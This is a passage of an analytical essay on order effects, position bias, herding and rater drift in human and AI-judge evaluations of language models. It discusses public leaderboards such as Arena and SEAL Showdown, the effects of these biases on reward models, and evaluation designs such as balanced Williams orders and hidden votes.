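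Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points, 1112.6 to 1093.6, on 20 September 2025. That ranking is long out of date, but it shows how small a lead at the top can be. A position effect of 23 points could have reversed that lead if Claude had always appeared in the favoured position and GPT-5 Chat had appeared in each position equally often. If Claude had appeared in the favoured position 60% of the time, it would have gained less than 5 points.

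*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since the method selects the most influential votes, while a position effect does not. Still, a small bias can determine which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

Collecting more votes makes such a bias look more convincing. In even contests, a model's margin of error is about 681/√n Elo points, where n is its number of votes. That is 22 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets for listing a model, and 5 points after 20,000. A 7-point bias would be within the margin of error at 1,000 votes, but at 20,000 it would look like a real lead.

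### What random sides leave behind

Randomly assigning models to sides does not completely remove a position effect. With η = 0.2, a model that would win 60% of its votes without the effect wins 64.7% on the favoured side and 55.1% on the other. The average is 59.9%, so its lead shrinks from 70.4 Elo points to 69.7.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive a general rule while studying AI judges, and the algebra applies equally to people. For models of nearly equal quality, balanced sides multiply the true lead by about

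$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(\eta/2)$$

where D is the first slot's share of the votes minus the second slot's when two answers are equally good. With η = 0.2, D is 0.10 and the lead shrinks by 1%. If an AI judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the lead remains.

If every lead shrinks by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, though the models become harder to tell apart. The ranking can change when a leaderboard combines judges with different biases. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, the combined results of several AI judges put claude-v1 first when the calculation left out the order in which answers were shown. When order was included, GPT-4 came first, as it did in human votes.

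Because the formula squares D, opposite habits do not cancel out. Suppose half of all voters favor the left-hand answer by 1 unit of log odds and the other half favor the right-hand answer by the same amount. Each side still wins exactly half the votes, but a true win rate of 60% is measured as 57.9%, which shrinks a 70-point lead to 56 points.

### How much is each vote worth?

Printed margins of error usually assume that votes are independent. Suppose 15 raters each judge the same 100 pairs of outputs, which gives 1,500 votes. If they all see the pairs in one order, or can see each other's votes, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

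$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where n is the number of votes, m is the number of votes per pair, and r is the correlation between two votes on the same pair. Statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. With r = 0.1 it is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the 1,500 votes are worth 625. The margin of error for the lead of one model over the other should then be 27 Elo points instead of 18.

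Recruiting more raters for the same pairs barely helps, so the money would be better spent on new pairs. With 150 raters per pair, the 15,000 votes would be equivalent to 943 independent votes, and adding more raters could never raise that figure above 1,000.

Raters also agree when one answer is better, so r does not measure herding alone. The formula still applies if the aim is to learn how the models compare on other prompts, because 15 votes on one prompt are weak evidence about the others.

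On public arenas, most pairs get only one vote, but the same person may vote many times. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that use computers, therefore groups votes by voter when it calculates margins of error. It publishes no margin when there are too few voters for the calculation to work. Randomly assigning sides prevents a voter's preference for the answer on the left from consistently favouring one model, but a preference for blunt answers can still do so.

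Copilot Arena calculates its margins of error by resampling individual votes. Chi and colleagues report that 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about seven each, so the margins are probably somewhat too narrow. Outsiders can't correct for repeat voters in Arena itself because its public data do not identify voters, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. The problem may be modest there. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, fewer than three each, although an average can hide some very active voters.

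Arena's video leaderboard did allow several votes on one pair. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Discord users could vote on videos made from other users' prompts, and the site revealed the models' names after two votes. Arena counted only the votes cast before the reveal. With two votes per pair and r = 0.1, about 9% of the information is lost. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

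### Arena

Herding usually happens when raters see earlier votes, but visitors to Arena's text leaderboard write their own prompts and see no earlier votes on the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names as soon as a visitor votes, and votes cast after that do not affect the ranking.

An Arena voter's own votes still form a sequence. If she continues the conversation, Arena draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published when the site was called LMArena, reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes.

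Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini scores fell less when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The order of the comparisons mattered, but the voters may not have been biased. A model may write worse when it has to continue another model's text, in which case the voters correctly judged its answer to be worse.

Arena found two further biases after it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons in March 2026. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry calculation, but the changelog does not give their sizes.

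This is good evidence that position can influence people on a live leaderboard, though here it favours the first answer, whereas the HelpSteer2 gap favoured the second. People in the middle of a chat may want to continue and so choose the first acceptable answer. Arena also discards their skipped votes, which leaves only choices for one side or the other.

Randomly assigning models to the left or right would nearly cancel raters' preference for the left side, but not their preference for a familiar company. Suppose that 40% of one-model chats use company X's models and 5% use company Y's, and that a model's log odds of winning rise by 0.1 when it comes from the same company as the model in the rater's one-model chat. When a model from X is compared with one from Y, X's model gains an average of 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.035 in log odds, or about 6 Elo points, because more people were already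 using X.

### SEAL Showdown

Every comparison on SEAL Showdown includes the model the user has already chosen to chat with. During the chat, the site occasionally offers to compare that model with a challenger, and the user can decline before either answer appears. If she accepts, both answers load side by side without names, and she picks the left, the right, "both good" or "both bad". The site then reveals the names, continues the chat from the winning answer, and suggests switching to the winner. After a tie, the chat continues from the current model's answer.

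A user may favour the model in use because its style is familiar, or favour the challenger because they are tired of that style. Either habit would affect popular models most. A model that wins one comparison by luck can also become the model in use for the next. Scale AI therefore adds a fixed intercept to the Bradley-Terry model to account for a general preference for one side, and an indicator for the model in use. These two effects can be separated only if the model in use appears on both sides. Scale AI does not report either value, so readers cannot tell whether being the model in use helps or hurts.

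In Scale AI's report, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after adjustments for length and formatting. Adjusting for loading time alone swapped the top two models, moving GPT-5 Chat to first place and Gemini 2.5 Pro to second. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. They could also favor the slower answer because it finishes last and is fresher in their minds. Scale AI warns that something it did not measure could explain the pattern.

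### compar:IA

Visitors to compar:IA, the French government's arena, can react to single messages and vote on the whole conversation. Termignon and colleagues report that the leaderboard uses both kinds of judgment. Visitors see the models' names and estimated energy use only afterwards.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that model A won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive French votes from the site. If A was always the answer on the left, that rules out an average position effect of more than about 2 Elo points. However, they say the even split is consistent with the dataset's "balanced construction". If the site's staff balanced the labels after people had voted, the split can't be used to measure the effect of an answer's position on the screen.

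Some of the votes may also depend on each other. Schools use the site, and groups discuss the answers in its workshops. Because visitors don't need accounts, analysts can't tell which votes came from the same person or class. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error treat all votes as independent.

### Could published ranks influence the votes?

A voter can't favour the top-ranked model if she doesn't know which answer it wrote. Hiding the names can fail, because a voter may recognise a model's style or ask for its name. Arena discards votes where the prompt asks for a model's name, which made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025. Blinding is also weaker on compar:IA when users pick the two models themselves, as they did for 19% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, because they know both names and only have to guess which is which.

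The effect could be large enough to matter. In the CoBBLEr experiment, falsely saying that a majority preferred an answer seemed to raise its chances of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. If voters recognised the leading model in one vote out of ten, and its rank raised its chances by the same amount in those votes, its overall win rate would rise by 1.2 percentage points, or about 8 Elo points. Voters who enjoy seeing a favourite lose would lower its win rate.

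The available evidence on whether a model's public rank changes how people vote is indirect. Chiang and colleagues saw the number of votes jump when they added new models or updated the leaderboard, so publicity attracts voters, but this does not show that it changes their choices. Comparing a model's scores from before and after its release could help. Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, before the models have a public rank, and Arena marks these scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A rise after the release could come from the model's reputation, but also from new voters, prompts and opponents. Telling a random half of voters a false rank would be a better test.

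Unlike listeners in the music-market experiments, Arena's voters don't choose which models to compare. Arena may show new and leading models more often, but it gives less weight to each vote on a pair that appears often, so extra exposure alone should not raise a model's score.

### Comparing models from different years

A leaderboard that runs for years compares models that may never have been rated by the same voters. Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so LMArena fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points to compare scores from different dates. If voters' tastes change, the gaps between Mixtral and the other models change too, even if the models themselves are unchanged.

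Voters who merely become stricter with both answers will still prefer the same one. A change in what voters value is harder to handle. Suppose model B beat model A in 60% of votes in 2024, and the site then retired A. In 2026, model C beats B in 60% of votes, so the leaderboard puts C 141 points above A. But if voters have become better at spotting invented facts, they might now prefer B to A 70% of the time, which would put C 218 points above A. The leaderboard still shows the smaller gap because it relies on the 2024 votes to compare A and B, and nobody will notice because A no longer receives new votes.

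It is hard to tell how much people's tastes have changed. In data from April to July 2025, LMArena found that the influence of style on votes was fairly stable, although three months is a short time. The prompts changed more, with a larger share of coding and other hard questions. LMArena also says its new option to continue after voting is a main cause of changes in scores. A model's score can therefore change because the website has changed, even if the model and people's tastes have not.

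### What a reward model learns from a biased vote

A reward model's input normally includes the prompt and the answer but not the side of the screen where the answer appeared. If sides are assigned at random, η = 0.2, and the better answer should win 60% of the time, position decides about 5 labels in 100. Slightly more than half of these labels favor the worse answer. The rest of the effect is *label noise*, random mistakes in the training data.

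The reward model would learn about 99% of the true difference between two similar answers, by the same formula as for leaderboards. It would still rank them correctly, and a developer would need only about 2% more comparisons to make up for the lost precision. The developer would need nearly eight times as many comparisons with an AI judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time.

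The outcome is worse if each slot always holds answers from the same source. Suppose a developer puts the current model's answer first and the new model's second in every pair, and raters lean towards the second by 0.2. The reward model can't learn that the slot caused this preference, so it learns to reward whatever sets the new model's text apart. If the new model uses more headings, headings will earn a higher reward, and a language model trained on that reward will produce more of them.

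Order effects can still bias a comparison when one model's answers come second more often than the other's, but not always. If 70% of the new model's answers came second, it would gain 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08 in log odds, enough to win 52% of comparisons between equally good answers. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses in the HelpSteer2 data, any rater preference for the second response would have exaggerated those models' real advantage.

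Carry-over and drift also act as noise when raters score single answers in a random order. But if a batch alternates between a weak model and a strong one, contrast will keep raising the strong model's scores. If raters become stricter over a project and the newest model's answers all arrive in the last month, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to that model's style.

Visible votes can add noise or bias to a dataset built from forum scores. A comment that gets an early upvote by chance adds noise. If early upvotes usually go to well-known authors, a reward model trained on those scores may learn to reward answers that sound like them.

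These are predictions from the Bradley-Terry model, not measured effects. Developers could test them by having the same raters judge one set of pairs twice, with the answers in random order the first time and the new model's answer always second the next time. They could then train a reward model on each set of votes and check whether the one trained on the second set gives the new model's answers higher scores.

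## Which evaluation designs reduce the effects?

Projects can remove most order bias from average ratings by showing each rater the items in a separate random order. They can prevent most herding by hiding other people's verdicts from raters until they have submitted their own. Both measures require few resources. A large experiment on a forecasting website supports hiding verdicts, but the case for most order designs rests on arithmetic or established practice.

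In the table, "reasoning" marks designs supported by a logical argument or professional custom but not by an experiment that compares ratings with and without the design.

| Design | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random order for each rater | Carry-over and drift in averages | Shifts in single ratings | Very little | Reasoning |
| Sides swapped at random | Position effect in averages | Position effect in single votes | Very little | Reasoning |
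| Every pair shown both ways | Position effect in each pair | Random error | Twice as many judgments | Reasoning |
| Discarded practice items | Unsettled early scores | Later drift | Three to five items per session | Reasoning |
| Repeated reference outputs | Undetected drift | Carry-over | Extra ratings | Reasoning |
| Shorter batches and breaks | Fatigue | Unsettled scores at each new start | More raters or more practice items | Reasoning |
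| Comparisons in place of scores | Shifts that affect both answers equally | Position effect | No measure of absolute quality | Reasoning |
| Votes hidden until submission | Herding | Mistakes that raters share anyway | Raters learn less from each other | Experiment |
| Written judgment before discussion | Herding in the first judgment | Herding in later revisions | Time | Experiment on a similar task |
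| Second reviewer who does not see the first label | Anchoring on that label | Shared misunderstandings | A full second judgment | Reasoning |
| AI score revealed afterwards | Anchoring on the AI | Raters' own inconsistency | Slower rating | Experiment |

### A separate order for each rater

Shuffling the items separately for each rater turns a shift shared by all raters into noise that averages out. If order typically moves a single rating 4 points up or down, it shifts the average of 16 raters by only about 4/√16 = 1 point.

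A model's average score benefits in the same way. If raters score 500 of its outputs once each, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.2 points. But if a developer picks out the ten lowest-scoring outputs for inspection, each rating is still off by about 4 points, so she would need several raters per output.

Giving each rater a separate order also makes manipulation harder. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could lower a translation system's score by building batches in which its outputs always follow bad translations. They recommend separate orders but did not test them.

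Random order keeps the comparison between models fair when raters become stricter during a batch, but it doesn't correct the scores themselves. If raters are 3 points stricter by the end, some of them will rate each output late, so all the models lose about the same amount. Their scores then look low compared with scores from another project.

Some projects can't shuffle items freely. Beck and colleagues note that a model's needs often determine the order, as in *active learning*, where the model selects which items people should label next. These projects could still shuffle the items within each group the model selects.

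Temkit had three AI models each judge 21 items in one conversation, either with the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last, or with good and bad items mixed. When the good items came first, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit interprets this as drift, but a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. The mixed order produced no significant trend, though the models still leaned towards "no" overall. Judging each item in a fresh conversation avoids carry-over, but the developer has to resend the instructions each time.

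### Swapping sides

Randomly assigning sides stops a position effect from favouring one model. Showing every pair in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on position. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) used this method to compare two systems that write empathetic replies. An AI judge saw 500 pairs in both orders, and a system won only if the judge preferred it both times. All other results counted as ties.

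This took 1,000 judgments, which could instead have covered 1,000 different pairs with random sides. Covering more pairs is probably better for ranking models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated many small studies by sampling from a large set of expert translation ratings. With the same number of ratings, studies that rated each translation once gave more repeatable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice. The repeated ratings came from different raters rather than from swapping sides, but the trade-off is similar.

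A good compromise is to randomise the sides of every pair and repeat a tenth of the pairs with the sides swapped. This adds 10% to the number of comparisons and lets the project measure how often swapping the sides changes the rating.

People may remember a pair they have already rated, so a repeat should come much later. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored the same items on several scales in sessions about a week or more apart, with a new random order each time. A long gap makes earlier scores harder to remember, but it also gives a rater's standard more time to change.

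Asking a judge for reasons before its verdict may not reduce order effects. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* tested an AI judge that recorded its findings on each part of the task before choosing a winner. When the two texts in each pair swapped sides, this judge kept its verdict on instruction-following for 21 of 30 pairs, compared with 23 for a judge that chose without recording findings. For creative quality, the figures were 24 and 25. There is no sign here that recording findings helped, but the differences are too small to show that it made the judge less consistent.

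### Practice items and references

Practice items let a rater get used to the scale before her scores count. Under the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), laboratories begin a viewer's first session with about five practice items and discard those scores. Later sessions need only about three. The standard also calls for training examples that show the range of faults in the test but use different pictures.

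The same approach should work for model outputs if the practice items include an excellent answer and a very bad one, so that raters know the range of quality from the start. Five practice items add 25% to a batch of 20 but only 5% to a batch of 100.

Reference outputs help correct for rating drift later in a session. A project can show raters the same output near the start, middle and end, and compare its average scores. If the average falls from 62 to 55, the raters have become stricter, and the analyst could add up to 7 points to late scores.

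Correcting one rater's scores for drift by having them score the same reference output twice would add mostly noise. If random error has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 17. Averaging over 12 raters reduces this to 4.9 points, which is still too much to measure a drift of 7 points well. Raters may also recognise the reference and repeat their earlier score, which would hide a real change. Using several references of known quality reduces both problems.

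Reference items also make the range of quality more similar across tests. ITU recommends including items from the extremes of the scale when the test items cover a narrower range. The laboratory can tell viewers that these are the best and worst cases, or mix them in without comment. Speech researchers could use this method to reduce the range-equalizing bias that Cooper and Yamagishi found.

A more thorough method is to put a reference beside every item. In the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) test plan, viewers see an original video and a processed version twice, in random order, and score both without knowing which is which. The analyst uses the difference between the two scores, so a shift that affects both cancels out. VQEG chose this method partly because earlier tests had shown it to be insensitive to context. However, it takes longer and needs a reliable original. A human translation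 may serve as one, but a request to write a poem has no obvious equivalent.

### Shorter batches and comparisons

ITU limits sessions to half an hour. Shorter sessions should reduce fatigue. But careful workers in the translation data showed the most carry-over early in a batch, so splitting a 100-item batch into thirds for three workers would keep all of them in that early stage. It is probably better to have the same rater return after a break and do a few practice items.

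Breaks don't fix a standard that changes from day to day, so each session should include every model.

Pairwise comparison cancels a shift that affects both scores equally, but it adds a position effect and doesn't show whether either answer is good. It can also take more work, because comparing every pair of four models takes six judgments per prompt, while scoring each model takes four. Comparisons are useful for ranking models, and scores are useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.

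### What happened when a forecasting site hid its forecasts

The best test of hiding other people's judgments comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. Users could normally see the site's average forecast and other users' individual forecasts before making their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked with the site to hide both from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. Everyone could still see the average forecast from Wall Street analysts.

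The researchers paired each forecast from a user who could not see the other forecasts with one made at about the same time by a user who could. They compared the two groups' average forecasts for 103 earnings announcements, each with at least 15 pairs. The average from users who could not see the other forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the announcements.

Individual forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, when users could not see other forecasts. But these forecasts differed more from each other, so more of their errors cancelled out in the average. When users could see other forecasts, the spread was about 11% narrower.

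The evidence from these 103 announcements is weaker than the paper suggests. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. Companies that report in the same quarter also face some of the same economic surprises, so the results are not fully independent.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made a forecast without seeing other users' forecasts, then saw those forecasts and could revise their own. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were small. After the revisions, the error rose from 7.44 to 7.45 cents per share for Apple and from 3.4 to 3.9 cents for Ford, but fell from 53 to 50 cents for Gilead.

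In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other forecasts until users had made their own. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time after the change, for the same companies. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the gain was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could be due to chance. There was no comparison site that kept its forecasts visible, so other changes on Estimize or on Wall Street may have contributed to the improvement.

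These results should apply best to ratings that aim at a correct answer, such as whether a program works. Preferences can't be checked against an outcome like a company's published earnings, but developers still need to know what people would choose on their own.

### Judging first and talking later

Raters can discuss outputs without losing their independent judgments if each rater first writes down a score and a reason, and the project saves these before anyone sees a colleague's view. The project can then average the initial scores and use the discussion to find factual errors or unclear instructions. The Estimize pilot is the closest test, since it recorded people's forecasts before and after they saw each other's. The trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning found no detectable advantage for whoever opened a discussion, but all its reviewers had written reviews first,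 so it doesn't show what would happen without those reviews.

Second reviewers should not see the first label. Suppose two people each label 80% of items correctly, each label is either "safe" or "unsafe", and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of items, and both are wrong on 4%. If the second person instead sees the first label and accepts it without checking half the time, agreement rises to 84%. That looks like better quality, but both are now wrong on 12% of items, so double-checking misses three times as many errors.

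Independent review costs more because the second person has to judge every item properly, and a third has to settle the 32% of cases where the first two disagree. It also doesn't correct misunderstandings that both reviewers share. For example, if the instructions define "unsafe" badly, both may independently make the same mistake.

The same precaution applies to AI scores, since participants in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues usually deferred to an assessment they saw before making their own. According to the University of New Hampshire page that describes the experiment, developers also often use people's corrections to improve the AI judge, so a judge whose scores influenced those corrections is then trained on its own mistakes.

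Scoring first avoids this problem but gives raters no help with long answers and complicated criteria. The University of New Hampshire page proposes having experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, and having an AI model search the answers for them. For a question about limescale, an expert might list "use vinegar" and "rinse the kettle afterwards". This way, people contribute their knowledge before they see any AI score. The page doesn't report a comparison with ordinary scoring, so the advantage remains a reasonable prediction.

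### What raters lose when votes are hidden

Hiding votes can keep people from learning from each other. Seeing other people's forecasts made individual Estimize users more accurate. In experiments, Agranov and colleagues also found some benefits from seeing other people's choices, as did Celis and colleagues. Draws and colleagues note that some crowdsourcing projects let workers see each other's judgments because collaboration can improve quality.

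A project that averages its ratings can usually accept that drawback, because it needs an accurate average more than accurate individual judgments. Raters can still learn from the other judgments if they see them after submitting their own. But if a rater sees after every item that most people disagreed with her, she may adjust her standard before the next one. Her vote on item 8 would then be independent of the other votes on that item, but not of the group's opinion about items 1 to 7. Showing the results at the end of the batch, or only for practice items, reduces this influence.

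Large websites have another reason to show votes, which is that totals help people decide where to look. The site can do this job itself by sending raters to items with few judgments, without showing them any totals. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule for choosing which pair of models to compare next. The chance of choosing pair a is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_a}{N_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{N_a+1}}$$

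where $N_a$ is the number of comparisons so far and $v_a$ is the estimated variance of the results. The expression is the amount by which one more vote should reduce the uncertainty about the pair. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

SEAL Showdown can't follow the rule exactly, because every comparison includes the user's current model. Its comparisons were still spread more evenly across models than popularity was.

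Steering voters towards neglected items is good for measurement, but it sends some of their attention to poor items, whereas sorting by popularity can draw it to promising ones. If a site's main goal is to find a few good answers, it could instead drop items that do badly in an initial round of hidden votes.

### A plan for four models and twelve raters

Having one rater judge every model's answer to a prompt is a good start, because a strict rater then lowers all the models' scores, not just one model's. In the simulations of *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, this design about doubled the chance that a repeated English–German study would agree with the original on every significant difference between systems. But the rater also sees the answers close together, so their order matters.

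There are 24 possible orders, too many to use equally with 12 raters. With random orders, A might happen to come first for six of them. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to balance the effect of the previous item with far fewer orders. An even number of models needs only as many orders as there are models, and an odd number needs twice as many. For four models, this set works:

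| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | B | D | C |
| 4 to 6 | B | C | A | D |
| 7 to 9 | C | D | B | A |
| 10 to 12 | D | A | C | B |

Every model appears once in each column, so three raters see it in each place. If scores fall by 2 points from each place to the next, every model loses an average of 3 points and the gaps between them stay the same. Each model also comes directly after every other model in exactly one row.

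Rotating the letters would not balance which model follows which. The orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each model in each position once, but A comes directly after D in three of the four. Suppose D's answer is so bad that whatever follows it gains 8 points by contrast. With the rotated orders, A would gain an average of 6 points and the other models nothing. With the Williams orders, A, B and C would each follow D once and gain an average of 2 points, so the comparison among those three would be fair.

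The comparison with D is still slightly unfair. D never follows itself, so it gains nothing, and the other models' leads over it are 2 points too large. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* fixes this by repeating the last model in each row. The orders become ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB. Each model, including D, now has one score in five that follows D, so all four gain 1.6 points on average. This takes 25% more ratings, and the fifth answer should respond to a new prompt so that raters don't score the same text twice.

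The four original orders also don't balance influences that last for more than one item. A and C are never two places apart, and neither are B and D. If D's dreadful answer still affects the item after next, A and C can benefit but B cannot. With 12 raters, this is easy to fix by giving each of them one of these orders:

ABCD, ACDB, ADBC, BADC, BCAD, BDCA, CABD, CBDA, CDAB, DACB, DBAC, DCBA

Each model now comes directly after every other model three times, and two places after every other model twice. Williams found that such sets exist whenever the number of models is a prime or a power of a prime, such as 4, 5 or 7. The set above needs no more ratings than the plan with three raters per order, and the rating software only has to assign the orders. Sailer's *williams* function in the statistics program R generates the smaller sets.

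In longer sessions, the joins between prompts can upset the balance. A rater who repeats ABDC for five prompts goes from C back to A four times. Across the four original rows, the joins pair only A with C and B with D. After five prompts on every row, A has followed C nine times for every five times it has followed B. Showing the same reference output between prompts fixes this, because each model then follows the reference equally often.

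Balancing the order doesn't reduce random error. With 12 raters and one prompt, the uncertainty about the gap between two models is about as large as it was for the reference output, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Results from one prompt are also weak evidence of how the models do on others. Using 25 prompts would reduce that 10-point margin to about 2, if the models' relative quality were the same on all of them.

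### What to record, and what to check

Published checklists help with planning. The one by Draws and colleagues has 12 questions, each about a different bias. The herding question is whether the task gives workers any idea of how other people judged the items, and the anchoring question is whether workers could rely too heavily on one reference point. Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 studies from a crowdsourcing conference and could not rule out anchoring in 22 of them. Only eight of the papers discussed any of the biases that might have affected their data.

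Draws and colleagues also used the checklist on their own project, in which workers labelled the viewpoints of search results. In a pilot, a worker's first label had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of her later labels. The researchers then removed ambiguous results and recruited more experienced workers, and the correlation fell to 0.04.

The drop in correlation doesn't prove that the changes reduced anchoring. A worker who tends to choose favourable labels will produce a positive correlation even if her first label has no influence on the rest. The two rounds also had only 109 and 56 workers, so a drop of this size could be due to chance. A more direct test would have included the previous label and the item's true viewpoint in the analysis.

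A checklist completed in advance can't show what actually happened, so a project also needs records that let others check for order effects and herding. For each judgment, it should save and report the following:

- The rater's anonymous identifier, the item's place in the batch and the item before it. A lagged regression can then estimate carry-over.
- The side on which each answer appeared. A position term in the Bradley-Terry model estimates the average preference for one side, and swapped pairs show how often it decides a verdict.
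- The time of each judgment and any breaks. Comparing reference scores early and late in a session, and from one day to the next, can reveal drift.
- Everything the rater could see besides the outputs, including votes, AI scores and model names. If a random tenth of the judgments hide this information, comparing them with the rest measures its influence.
- Her first judgment and any revision, with the time at which other judgments became visible. The analyst can calculate the result from each set and report both.
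- How many people judged each item and how many items each person judged. The effective sample size then shows how far repeated votes overstate the evidence.
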